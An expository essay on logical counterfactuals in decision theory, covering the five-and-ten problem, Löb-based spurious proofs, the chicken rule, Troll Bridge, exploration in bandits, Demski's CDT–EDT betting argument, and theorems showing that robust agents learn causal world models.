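The agent takes the $10 by default and takes the $5 only if it proves that the $5 pays more. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though proving this seems impossible.

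Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets 5, and if it takes the $10 it gets 0". The agent can prove P as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent's search then finds a proof with x = 5 and y = 0, so the agent takes the $5.
3. The universe program returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10. A material conditional with a false antecedent is true, so the second half of P is true as well.
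5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.

The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Löb's theorem, which dates from 1955, covers the step from line 5 to line 6. If a system of arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that":

□(□P → P) → □P

Line 5 is enough to prove P, though it looks far too weak, because we can use a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "if L is provable, then P is true". Suppose L is provable. Then the system can prove "if L is provable, then P is true", and it can also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof. So it can prove P, and by line 5, P is true. This shows that if L is provable, then P is true, which is what L states. So L is provable, and therefore P is too.

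*Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the $10 because it can prove that taking it pays nothing, and it can prove this because it rejects the $10. Searching longer doesn't help, since it only gives the agent more chance of finding the proof. Experience doesn't help either, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never learns what taking it pays.

The problem is partly due to the agent's design, which makes taking the $5 the response to a proof and taking the $10 the default. An agent that treated the two acts alike could look for any proof of what both pay and take the one with the higher proved payoff. If it checked short proofs first, it would take the $10, because the true payoffs follow from the universe program in a few lines. But if somebody replaced that program with a long and complicated one that provably gives the same results, a proof of the true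 payoffs would have to work through the complications. A spurious proof could bypass them and might now be shorter.

Making the agent slightly unsure of its situation often changes little. If it is 95% certain that it faces the five-and-ten problem, the same proof can still mislead it about that case.

People also make absurd predictions about acts they won't take. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might think she would have to be blind to take the $5. This does her no harm because the $5 still looks worse and she still takes the $10, whereas the formal agent's absurd prediction is about the better act.

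### Taking any act one proves one will not take

The usual remedy is the chicken rule. Before the agent compares its options, it looks for a proof that it won't take one of them. If it finds such a proof, it takes that option immediately.

If arithmetic is consistent, the agent never finds a proof that it won't take the $10, because finding one would make it take the $10. Tracing the agent's program would then give a second proof in arithmetic, that the agent does take the $10, contradicting the first.

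The rule stops the spurious proof at line 2. Suppose again that P is provable. The universe program also lets the agent prove that taking the $10 pays 10. Taking the $10 can't pay both 0 and 10, so the agent can prove that it won't take the $10, and the chicken rule then makes it take the $10. The universe program returns 10, which makes P false. The agent can no longer show that P is true if P is provable, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

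Slepnev's agent follows the rule without a separate instruction, because a proof that it won't take an act would let it prove any payoff for that act.

An agent that uses probabilities can follow a version of the rule by taking any act to which it gives a probability of zero. This guarantees that P(S | A) is defined for every act, as EDT needs. In a stricter version, the agent takes any act whose probability is below a small threshold. With a threshold of one in a thousand, an agent that is 99.95% sure it won't take an act takes it. The agent then gets some experience of every act, including those it would normally avoid.

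The obvious drawback is that the agent can't know its own choice until it makes it, however easy the choice is to predict. Also, if the agent's logic is inconsistent, it can prove anything, so it would prove that it won't take the first act on its list and then take that act, however harmful. With the stricter version, even a sound agent sometimes takes a bad act because it was so sure it wouldn't.

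### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, describes a problem in which protection against spurious proofs leads to a new false prediction. In *Troll Bridge*, he credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. In the first version, the payoffs are:

| What happens | Payoff |
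|---|---|
| The agent stays off the bridge | 0 |
| The agent crosses and arithmetic is consistent | 10 |
| The agent crosses and arithmetic is inconsistent | −10 |

Like Slepnev's agent, this one takes the act with the highest provable payoff, so it would take the $10 in the five-and-ten problem. On the bridge, it can reason like this:

1. Suppose that arithmetic proves that crossing pays −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
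3. The agent can prove that staying off pays 0, so it would cross only if it had also proved that crossing pays 10 or 0.
4. Crossing then has two different provable payoffs even though the agent crosses, so arithmetic is inconsistent.
5. The troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
6. Therefore, if arithmetic proves that crossing pays −10, crossing does pay −10.
7. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves that crossing pays −10.

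The agent finds this proof and stays off the bridge.

Demski thinks the refusal to cross is reasonable. The agent acts only on proofs, and it can't prove that arithmetic is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe. But he objects that the agent is certain the bridge would explode, when it ought to be unsure. In the agent's model, the consistency of arithmetic spuriously depends on whether the agent crosses the bridge.

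He calls the problem "the real smoking lesion", since the two cases match closely:

| | Smoking lesion | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault | A gene | Inconsistent logic |
| Act that the fault encourages | Smoking | Crossing |
| Harm that the fault causes | Cancer | An explosion |
| Agent that refuses to act | EDT agent | Proof-searching agent |

Both agents add the supposed act to what they know and see what follows, just as they would if they had observed the act.

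A second version uses probabilities and makes the refusal much harder to defend. The agent assigns probability zero to any statement that can be disproved in arithmetic. It follows the chicken rule if either act has probability zero. Otherwise, it takes the act with the higher expected utility and stays off the bridge in a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

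Suppose arithmetic proves that crossing yields −10. The agent is certain of whatever is provable, so it expects −10 from crossing and would cross only by following the chicken rule. The troll would then blow up the bridge, and the agent would get −10. As before, Löb's theorem turns this argument into a proof that crossing yields −10.

An agent that weighed the risks might think there was a 1% chance that it would cross because of the chicken rule. Crossing would then be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8 points. The agent in the example refuses to cross whatever the chance is, and would still refuse if it lost only a millionth of a point in the explosion. Demski also describes a learning agent that might cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 points each time, and then find the proof and stop.

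The first reader to reply thought the agent's reasoning was sane. The reader argued that to cross, the agent would have to prove that crossing is a good idea, and so prove its own consistency. Only an inconsistent system can do that, so the bridge would blow up. Demski admitted that the reasoning isn't obviously pathological, but compared it to judging a chess move. A player has to work out what follows from a move before deciding that it's insane. If she instead assumes that only a lunatic would play it, and that a lunatic would go on to lose, she may avoid a good move merely because she avoids it.

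The reader answered that Troll Bridge is a rare case, in which an agent that needs proof before it acts can prove that an act would be insane before working out its consequences. He asked Demski to show how such an agent could make this mistake in chess. He also denied that the agent treats its sanity as something it controls. A man who jumps off a roof only when he can falsely prove that jumping is wise doesn't choose whether he is insane by choosing whether to jump. Others added that the state of the agent's logic controls what it does. Demski agrees, but objects that the agent acts as though the control ran the other way, even if it doesn't believe that it controls arithmetic. Causal decision theorists make the same criticism of an EDT agent that refuses to smoke.

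The reader's defence works for an agent that can act only on proofs. It doesn't explain why an agent that can weigh a small risk against a large gain should treat the risk as a certainty.

Another objection is that a real agent can prove only finitely many things, and Löb's theorem doesn't hold for such a limited system. Demski thinks the argument needs only an agent that respects the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. A reader also noticed that the proof depends on what the agent does by default. Demski replies that if the default changes, the troll can change what counts as a dumb reason.

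Agents can't just drop the chicken rule, because the spurious proofs it blocks would return, and those arise in much more ordinary problems. Demski considers concluding either that agents need a full account of logical counterfactuals or that Troll Bridge is too hard and they must accept failing it. Another suggestion is to treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. An agent could then have sensible expectations about an act it gives zero probability, and might avoid both problems. But somebody would still have to explain what makes those expectations sensible.

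### A graph and a proof search

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) look for a procedure that could identify an agent's best act from a description of any world and the agent in it. The procedure need not be practical to run, since its purpose is to define what a good decision is.

Their first attempt uses a graph like FDT's, with a variable for the output of each algorithm, and intervenes on the agent's output. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 2, mutual defection pays each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. The opponent copies the agent's decision 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. If the graph shows this correctly, the calculation is easy:

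- Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6
- Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

The attempt fails because, as with FDT, nobody knows how to get this graph from a description of the world. A procedure for doing so would have to recognise the agent's algorithm, even in another programming language or in deliberately obscure code, and separate it from the random part of the opponent's behaviour. It would also need a rule for how a change in one algorithm's output affects others, which is easy for an opponent that runs "do what the agent does" but not for one that relies on a rough model of the agent and never refers to its code.

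Soares and Fallenstein's second attempt replaces the graph with a search for proofs. The procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, looks for a proof in arithmetic that some act would lead to it. It returns the first act that has such a proof. No ordinary program can determine in general whether a proof exists, so they give the procedure an oracle that can.

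This procedure works in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. No act provably leads to 3, and cooperating provably leads to 2, so the procedure returns "cooperate". But it fails on a simpler problem. Suppose a program can output High, Med or Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and always outputs Low. The best act is High. However, one can prove in arithmetic that the program doesn't output Med, and therefore that if it outputs Med, it gets 3. If the procedure checks Med before High, it returns Med.

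The procedure does better when the agent it evaluates is also running it. Suppose there were a proof in arithmetic that this agent won't take some act. Then there would also be a proof that the act leads to the best outcome on the list. The procedure would therefore return either that act, which would contradict the first proof, or another act that provably leads to the best outcome. So either the agent gets the best outcome or there are no spurious proofs.

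The guarantee covers an agent's judgement of its own options, but not of other agents' options. An agent that makes good choices for itself could still give bad advice to the program that always outputs Low. Like Slepnev's agent, the search is also limited by its need for a proof of an exact outcome.

### False implications that do no harm

Writing as cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, Slepnev shows how proofs can guide a choice in a world that contains only mathematical sentences. Let A be a sentence that stands for an act and U a sentence that stands for a good outcome. He defines A to be true exactly when arithmetic proves that A implies U:

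A ↔ □(A → U)

A sentence that satisfies an equation like this, in which it refers to its own provability, is called a modal fixed point. It corresponds to an agent that acts if it can prove that acting leads to the good outcome, and otherwise refrains. Four cases show how it behaves:

| When U is true | A | U |
|---|---|---|
| Always | True | True |
| Never | False | False |
| When A is true | True | True |
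| When A is false | False | True |

U comes out true in every case where it can. Neither sentence causes the other, and both are fixed facts about numbers.

With more acts and outcomes, an agent using the method lists all the provable sentences of the form "if these acts, then this outcome". It then carries out the acts in the sentence with the best outcome, using a fixed order to break ties.

Slepnev at first claimed that false implications would never appear on the list. Fallenstein found a counterexample in the five-and-ten problem. Suppose the fixed order puts "take the $10" first. Taking the $10 provably pays 10, and nothing pays more, so arithmetic can prove that the agent takes the $10. It can therefore prove that the agent doesn't take the $5, which implies that if the agent takes the $5, it gets 10. This false implication is on the list, but it only ties with the true one about the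 $10, and the agent takes the $10.

Fallenstein's corrected claim is that the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no false implications. As with the 2015 procedure, an act can have a false implication on the list only if the agent provably won't take it, and then the list also links that act to the best outcome. The agent therefore picks a sentence that contains the best outcome. Because it carries out the acts in that sentence, the implication isn't vacuous, and the agent gets the best outcome. A reader concluded that a good method needs to eliminate only the "malignant" false predictions about untaken acts.

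This result doesn't lead the agent to cross the troll's bridge. The proof that crossing yields −10 doesn't rely on a proof that the agent stays off, so it isn't one of the false implications that the result covers. The agent gets the best outcome it can prove, which is the 0 for staying off.

Demski proposed a way to use the method when the agent cannot work out exact payoffs. The agent could look for proofs that an act's expected payoff is at least some amount, and take the act with the highest proven lower bound. He noted that there would then be infinitely many possible outcomes, so the agent would have to stop searching after a set time.

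### Avoiding impossible suppositions

All these methods involve working out what would follow if a program gave an output that it doesn't give. Some researchers think agents can choose without doing this.

Under one proposal, counterfactual nonrealism, there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. While the agent is still deciding, it doesn't know which act it will take, and it can use conditionals to compare the possibilities. Once it has acted, it knows what it did, and every conditional about the other acts is trivially true.

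*Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* supports this with a game in which two players get 10 each if both choose A and nothing otherwise. The second player hears either that both players will make the same choice or that the first player will choose A. Both statements are true, and she chooses A after hearing either. She treats the first player's choice as varying with her own if she hears that the choices will match, and as fixed if she hears that the first player will choose A, although the only physical difference between the cases is what she was told.

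Under nonrealism, two agents who know different things can disagree about whether an act was good, and no further fact settles which of them is right. Nonrealism also does not solve the five-and-ten problem. If the agent becomes sure, before acting, that it will take the $5, the conditional "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is trivially true, and the agent may take the $5 because of it.

A second proposal lets the agent's source code vary with its choice. Suppose a robot inspects its code, learns that it is program A, and takes act X. Later it runs A and finds that A outputs X. It then asks what would have happened if it had taken act Y. No possible world contains a robot that runs A and takes Y, but in some worlds the robot runs another program, B, and takes Y. In those worlds it would have seen B when it inspected its code. This resembles Kocurek's reading of "my decision procedure" as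 whichever procedure the agent would run in the situation it imagines.

The proposal blocks the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. The agent may be able to prove that program A takes the $5, but it can't infer anything from this about taking the $10, because in that case it wouldn't be running A. It therefore doesn't need the chicken rule. The drawback is that when the agent supposes it takes the $10, it must also suppose a different past, in which something led its programmers to write B instead of A.

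Critics worry that when an agent imagines having different code, it may also imagine a different world. Suppose an agent has faced many rounds of a game in which going left always paid 10 and going right pays 5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine code that would go right after all that experience. Such code may be likely only in a very different world, perhaps one where going right usually pays 100. The agent might then expect 100, go right and get 5. Defenders answer that it is even stranger to imagine a program that maximises money and still goes right, so an agent that goes right probably isn't a maximiser. That is a good reason to imagine different code, but it doesn't explain why the agent should keep the game's payoffs fixed when it does so.

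In the discussion of the cooperation game, Nesov suggests that the agent should try to prove that it wins if a certain decision is provable, instead of working out the consequences of each act. The agent then never needs to predict the results of acts it won't take.

The five-and-ten problem shows how this could work. Let winning mean getting $10, and let the agent take the $10 if it can prove "if it is provable that I take the $10, I win". Suppose it is provable that the agent takes the $10. Then it is provable that the agent wins, so the sentence the agent is looking for is also provable, and the agent takes the $10. So if it is provable that the agent takes the $10, it does take it. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that the agent takes the $10. Löb's theorem also led the earlier agent to take the $5, but here it leads the agent to take the $10, without any assumption about what the $5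 would pay.

An agent of this kind would still not cross the troll's bridge, but it would not have to predict that crossing leads to an explosion. It would stay off because it would have to prove that arithmetic is consistent before it could prove that it wins by crossing.

Nesov acknowledges that his approach replaces maximising utility with winning or not winning, and that getting back to maximising is harder than with the usual methods. If winning meant getting at least $5, either bill would count as a win. One reader raises the case of a driver who rescues a stranded traveller only if she predicts that he will pay her once they reach town. The reader objects that the traveller can't prove he wins by paying until somebody defines what the driver predicts. Without that definition, he can't rule out that a traveller who never pays would also reach town and keep his money.

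## How accurate the model must be

A dependence model can contain errors and still lead to the right choice, because the agent only has to rank the best option first. How much error the agent can tolerate depends on how much the options differ in value and on whether the errors shift their estimated values in the same direction.

### When an error changes the choice

Let V(A) be the true expected utility of option A and Est(A) the agent's estimate of it. Suppose that every estimate is within e of the true value. If B is the best option and A is any other, then:

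- Est(B) is at least V(B) − e.
- Est(A) is at most V(A) + e.

If B's true lead over A is more than 2e, then V(B) − e is greater than V(A) + e. Est(B) is therefore greater than Est(A), and the agent picks B.

The agent doesn't know the true values, but it can apply the same argument to its estimates. If it knows that its errors are no larger than e, and one option's estimate leads by more than 2e, that option is the best. If the lead is smaller, the agent may choose wrongly, but it loses at most 2e.

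The student deciding whether to study has a true chance of passing of 90% if she studies and 20% if she does not. Studying is worth 0.1 and not studying is worth −0.6, a gap of 0.7, so she is safe if both estimates are within 0.35 of the truth. The table shows what happens when she misjudges her chances:

| Estimated chance of passing (study / don't study) | Value of studying | Value of not studying | Largest error | Choice |
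|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% / 22% | −0.08 | −0.46 | 0.18 | Study |
| 85% / 25% | −0.35 | −0.25 | 0.45 | Don't study |
| 95% / 25% | 0.55 | −0.25 | 0.45 | Study |

Only the top row meets the condition. In the middle row she makes the wrong choice. In the bottom row her errors are just as large, but both estimates are too high, so most of the error cancels. An error that is the same for every option cancels completely, which is why the 18.8% cancer estimate in the smoking lesion did not affect the choice.

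Errors about dependence seldom cancel like this. If an agent holds a fact fixed but gives it the wrong probability, the error is the same for every option, as long as the fact is worth the same whichever option the agent takes. But if the agent wrongly lets the fact vary with the choice, the error differs between options. In XOR blackmail, wrongly treating the termites as dependent on the choice makes paying look $999,000 better than refusing, when it is really $1,000 worse for an owner whose choice can't affect them.

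When one option is worth much more than the other, even a rough model may be good enough. Suppose that the prediction in Newcomb's problem does vary with the choice and that the predictor is right 99% of the time. An agent that thinks the predictor is right only 60% of the time values one box at $600,000 and two at $401,000. It undervalues one box and overvalues two by $390,000 each, but it still takes one. If the predictor is really right 50.2% of the time, one box is worth $502,000 and two are worth $499,000. An agent that rounds the figure down to 50% takes two boxes and loses $3,000 in expectation. A two-boxer would not be persuaded by this calculation, because they disagree about the true values.

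The size of a model's prediction errors can therefore be a poor guide to the quality of the choices based on it. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) reports a similar result for machine-learning models that predict the results of actions in simulated tasks, where the prediction errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped. However, the paper attributes the failures to situations unlike those in training, not to errors that failed to cancel.

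### Options the agent never takes

An agent will usually discover that it has overestimated an option, because it takes the option and gets less than it expected. But it may never take an option it underestimates, so it never sees the result that would prove the estimate wrong. The five-and-ten problem is an extreme case, since the agent's false belief about the $10 bill stops it from testing that belief.

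Statisticians study this problem with a "two-armed bandit", a slot machine with two levers. Suppose the left lever always pays $5 and the right lever always pays $10, but the agent expects $5 from the left and only $3 from the right. It pulls the left lever every time and earns $5 a round less than it could. Because the left lever always pays what the agent predicted, nothing it sees gives it a reason to change its mind.

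Occasional random choices solve the problem. Suppose the agent picks a lever at random in 2% of rounds. It then pulls the right lever about once in 100 rounds, and after one pull it knows that the right lever pays $10. From then on it pulls the right lever except when a random choice selects the left one. Those mistakes cost an average of 5 cents a round, compared with the $5 a round it was losing before.

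*An environment for studying counterfactuals* discusses random choice as a way to keep every act's probability above zero, so that conditional probabilities are always defined. One commenter called this a hack. Another pointed out that nearly all methods for bandit problems rely on it. The first replied that a bandit problem has many rounds, so what the agent learns in one round can help it in later ones. In a one-time decision, a random choice teaches the agent nothing useful and only makes the calculation possible. This commenter would prefer a theory that relied on the uncertainty an agent naturally has before it finishes thinking. The post's author agreed that random choice is a hack, but thought that the source of the uncertainty is a separate question from how counterfactuals work.

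### When random choices mislead

Random choices give reliable information about a lever because the lever pays the same whether the agent pulls it deliberately or by chance. A predictor may not treat the two cases alike. Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem many times against a predictor who foresees what it will decide but can't foresee when it will choose at random:

| What the agent usually takes | Opaque box | Usual payoff | Payoff when it randomly does the opposite |
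|---|---|---|---|
| Both boxes | Empty | $1,000 | $0 |
| One box | Full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

In both rows, the agent's experience suggests that taking both boxes is $1,000 better. An agent that usually takes both boxes will therefore keep doing so. One that usually takes one box will learn from its random experiments to take both, and from then on it will find the opaque box empty. Its usual payoff falls by $999,000, but its random experiments still suggest that taking both boxes is $1,000 better.

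A causal decision theorist would say that the experiments worked. A random choice cuts the link between the act and the reasoning that normally produces it, much as an intervention does, so it shows what the act itself brings about. One-boxers want to know what would follow from a different decision, which a random act can't show because it is not a decision.

The second version of Troll Bridge, where the bridge explodes only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule, causes the same problem in another way. An agent that has only ever crossed because of the rule has seen an explosion every time. Each explosion makes it more confident that crossing is dangerous, although a deliberate crossing would be safe.

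*An environment for studying counterfactuals* considers letting an early stage of the agent's reasoning decide when to explore, so that a predictor could foresee those choices too. But in later stages the agent knows whether it is exploring, and when it isn't, it gives some acts a probability of zero, so the original problem returns. The post therefore proposes a test in which an agent predicts the results of every act and can infer from an observation whether it is about to explore. An agent passes if it earns a lot and its prediction for the act it takes is accurate. An agent that ignores the observation can calculate every prediction by conditioning, but it also loses whatever else the observation reveals.

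### What imagined alternatives can add

Experience with one option can sometimes correct beliefs about another, since the same hypothesis may apply to both. Di Tillio, Gilboa and Samuelson (2011), in *The Predictive Role of Counterfactuals*, give the example of John, who studies for an exam instead of going to a party. An observer doesn't know whether John would have passed if he had gone to the party. If John fails despite studying, the observer has good reason to think he would also have failed if he had gone to the party.

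In one model, a hypothesis is a set of possible histories of the world, and the agent gives each hypothesis a weight. Events refute some hypotheses, and the agent predicts what will happen next by comparing the total weights of those that remain. To work out what would have happened in a different history, it uses hypotheses that are consistent with what actually happened and imply something about the imagined case.

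How much an agent can say about a counterfactual depends on how well it has tested the relevant hypotheses. Nobody has to put a hand in a fire to know what would happen, because similar cases all support the same answer. Some plausible hypotheses imply that there would have been no crisis if the US government had rescued the bank Lehman Brothers in 2008, and others imply that there still would have been one. No past case helps to answer what the world would be like without gravity.

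Di Tillio and colleagues then ask whether an agent can improve its predictions by adding such conclusions to its evidence, as though it had observed them. They prove that a logically omniscient agent, which sees every consequence of its hypotheses, gains nothing. In the bandit example, suppose that every hypothesis the agent gives any weight implies that the right lever would have paid $3 or $5. Adding that conclusion to its evidence rules out only hypotheses that it already gave no weight, so its predictions stay the same. The agent therefore can't discover that the lever pays $10 merely by imagining a pull.

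Di Tillio and colleagues say that an agent has to predict what would follow from each option before it acts, so their result doesn't remove the need for a dependence model. The theorem is about using what the agent concluded about rejected options as evidence for later predictions.

A bounded agent, which can't consider every hypothesis at once, may benefit from working out what would have happened. It may notice a regularity it had overlooked, or realise that its weights have an absurd implication and revise them. Adding an assumption can also help when data are scarce, as when statisticians fill in missing measurements, but then the improvement comes from the assumption. People can fill in the missing cases to suit what they already believe, and Di Tillio and colleagues suspect that this happens in political arguments.

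A stricter kind of agent has hypotheses that each describe one complete history of the world. A hypothesis that fits the actual history cannot also describe a different one, so the agent may make excellent predictions about what will happen but have no beliefs about what would have happened otherwise.

### Demski's requirement

Demski (abramdemski, 2018) proposes in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* that nobody should be able to systematically correct the counterfactual expectations of an agent that learns. If the agent keeps taking an act and the results keep differing from its expectations in the same way, something is wrong with its model. He starts from the principle that if we suppose something that is true, the consequences we infer should also be true.

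His example is an unfair game of matching pennies. The agent picks heads or tails and wins 1 if the other player picks the same side. The other player sees the agent's pick first and picks the opposite, so the agent always gets 0. A CDT agent that holds the other player's pick fixed thinks the side it didn't choose would have won. Before each round, it tries to choose the side it least expects to choose. In the long run it expects ½ from each side, but it still gets 0 every time. An EDT agent expects 0 from each side, because it gets 0 whichever side it picks.

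The error of ½ is the same for heads and tails, so it does no harm while these are the only options. But if the agent can also refuse to play and receive ¼, the EDT agent refuses, while the CDT agent keeps playing because it expects ½, and receives nothing. An error that cancels among one set of options can therefore lead to a worse choice once there is another option that the error doesn't affect.

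One could reply that this CDT agent has misunderstood the game. The other player moves second, so the agent's pick influences the other player's, and a correct causal model would give 0 for both sides. Demski would agree, since he wants a rule that excludes models like the agent's. This reply is harder to make if the other player predicts the pick instead of seeing it, because causal decision theorists then hold the prediction fixed on principle, even though the results are the same.

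Demski concludes that an agent's counterfactual expectations should match its conditional expectations for any act it goes on taking. He finds some further support in mathematical results about when an agent would be content with its own way of choosing. Those results assume that the agent comes to expect the same utility from the particular act it takes as from making a choice in general. Matching expectations guarantee this, but he doesn't claim that they are the only way to achieve it.

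### The betting argument

Demski later turned the requirement into an argument about bets. Suppose that an agent gives an act a some positive probability, and that its causal value for the act, cdt(a), is higher than its conditional value, edt(a). A bookmaker can then make money from it in two steps:

1. Before the agent decides, the bookmaker sells it a bet. If the agent takes a, the bet pays cdt(a) minus the utility the agent actually gets. Otherwise it pays nothing.
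2. As the agent decides, the bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for half the price.

Before deciding, the agent evaluates the bet by its ordinary probabilities, so the bet is worth P(a) × (cdt(a) − edt(a)). This is positive, so the agent will pay a small price for the bet. When the agent decides, it uses its causal values. If it supposes that it takes a, it expects to get exactly cdt(a), so the bet looks worthless. If it supposes that it takes another act, the bet pays nothing. In both cases it sells the bet, and it loses half the price whatever it does. If edt(a) is higher than cdt(a), the bookmaker reverses the bet.

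In matching pennies, suppose that a win is worth $100, the agent cannot refuse, and it thinks it is equally likely to choose heads or tails. It expects $50 from heads by its causal model and $0 by conditional probability. Before the agent chooses, a bet that pays $50 minus the agent's winnings if it chooses heads is worth 0.5 × $50 = $25 to it. The bookmaker sells the agent this bet for $2 and buys it back for $1. The agent has lost $1 and given up a bet that would have paid $50 whenever it chose heads.

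The agent learns nothing between the two offers, which answers the objection that it has a good reason to change its mind because it knows more when it chooses. It considers what would happen under each act, and it wants to sell in every case. Another objection is that CDT is a rule for choosing and doesn't say what to believe, so the agent needn't bet on its causal values. That doesn't help with the second offer, because selling the bet is part of the choice that CDT is supposed to guide.

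A better defence is for the agent to look ahead. If it knows that the bookmaker will offer to buy the bet back, and that it will accept, it can see that the two deals together cost it $1 and refuse the first. It then avoids the loss, but only by turning down a bet it values at $25, because it can't trust itself to keep the bet. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a scenario in which the agent makes only one choice, so this defence isn't available, and following CDT loses it money on average. Their second scenario extends this to a sequence of choices in which the loss is certain.

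Losses like these may not be enough to choose between theories. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, argues that for almost any two decision theories, there are cases in which one does better on average than the other. He describes a case with a series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT.

The bookmaker can exploit a difference between the agent's causal and conditional values, but the bets don't show which of them is mistaken. The argument applies to the smoking lesion, for example, if the agent doesn't know whether she has the craving. Smoking is worth $813,000 to her by intervention and $398,000 by conditional probability. If she changed her causal values to match the conditional ones, she would stop smoking for no good reason. But she could also make them match by changing how she chooses. If she tossed a coin, smoking would no longer be evidence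 about her gene, and her chance of cancer would be 18.8% by either method.

The argument's most serious limitation is that it needs the act to have a positive probability. An agent that is certain it won't choose heads will pay nothing for a bet on heads. The less likely an act is, the less the bookmaker can charge, so the pressure to correct a belief is weakest for acts the agent hardly ever takes. If the agent takes an act only when a random process forces it to, a bet on that act pays only when the agent hasn't decided anything, so it is reasonable for the agent to sell the bet when it deliberately chooses something else. Demski answers that CDT is supposed to give good advice to every agent, including one that sometimes acts at random.

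Demski himself calls the restriction to acts that the agent keeps taking a "major caveat". CDT and EDT agents can agree about the results of everything they do and still behave differently. In XOR blackmail, the CDT agent refuses and the EDT agent pays. The EDT agent expects to find its house sound after paying, and the CDT agent, if it knows that it will refuse, expects to find termites. Both expectations are correct. The agents disagree only about what would have happened if they had chosen differently, which neither can check by experience. Demski suspects that the case requires updateless reasoning, because the predictor considers how the agent would respond to a letter that it may never really receive.

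He also does not think that an agent should simply calculate conditional expectations, because that kind of reasoning keeps it off the troll's bridge. He thinks the agent's values should almost always agree with the conditional expectations, but that it should arrive at them in some other way.

### What success at many tasks requires

An agent can make a single good choice with a rough model if one option is much better than the others. It has to know much more to choose well in many different circumstances. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove this in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* for agents that continue to choose well when somebody intervenes on their surroundings. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received an unfamiliar treatment. To judge the patients' risks without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their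 diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

Their theorem makes these main assumptions:

- A causal graph with a finite number of possible values for each variable describes the environment.
- The agent makes one decision, and the best decision depends on the state of the environment.
- The agent knows which intervention has taken place.
- The decision doesn't affect any of the environmental facts that determine its utility.

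In almost all decision problems, if the agent chooses optimally after every intervention in a large class, its choices are enough to determine the whole causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence its utility. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as when a variable changes how widely the results vary but not their average.

The proof relies on finding the points where the agent's choice changes. Suppose someone takes an umbrella whenever she thinks the chance of rain is above 60%. A machine makes it rain with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone. If she starts taking the umbrella when q reaches 50%, she must think the natural chance of rain is 20%, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. Richens and Everitt use many interventions like this to recover every part of the graph.

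Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem has an approximate version. An agent's regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible. If the regret after every intervention is at most δ, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and some weak causal links may not be detectable. For example, if the umbrella-carrier's choice could change anywhere between q = 48% and q = 52%, one could infer from her choices only that the natural chance of rain is between about 17% and 23%.

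Richens and Everitt also prove the converse. An agent whose causal model has probabilities that are off by a small amount ε can choose with regret proportional to ε. This is similar to the rule that an agent with errors of at most e loses at most 2e, but that rule starts from errors in the final values rather than in the causal model.

The assumption about the decision's effects excludes most of the cases in which a dependence model matters. It holds for someone predicting the weather but not for a student whose studying changes her chance of passing. Richens and Everitt expected that they could remove it, since it mainly simplifies the proofs. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version of the result for agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a robot moving around a factory and handling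 tools.

The follow-up *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) deals with agents that pursue many goals in one environment. Here actions do change the world. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent can follow instructions of up to n steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

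If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the agent's choices determine an estimate of P whose error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and sees which one it pursues. A good agent picks the one it is likelier to achieve, so its choices contain information about the probabilities. For P = 50%, the formula gives:

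| Longest goal (n) | Allowed shortfall (δ) | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|
| 101 steps | 90% | 22 percentage points |
| 101 steps | 10% | 7.5 percentage points |
| 10,001 steps | 10% | 0.75 percentage points |

An agent that can carry out long plans must therefore have an accurate model, even if it often fails. But an agent can do well by this standard and still be badly wrong about rare events. If P is 0.1%, n is 101 and δ is 10%, the error can be almost 0.5 percentage points, nearly five times the probability itself.

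Richens and colleagues also tested the method on simulated agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average.

The result provably doesn't hold for an agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its next action. Even if such an agent always chooses perfectly, we can't infer anything definite about the probabilities from its choices. This fits the ranking condition, because the agent needs to know only which action is best, not how likely that action is to succeed.

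Even an agent that can achieve every goal may not know the direction of some causal links. If two facts always change together at the same moment, the agent can plan well without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know this only if somebody may intervene on one of them directly, as in the 2024 theorem. The agent's choices contain enough information to build a model, but that doesn't prove that the agent uses one when it chooses.

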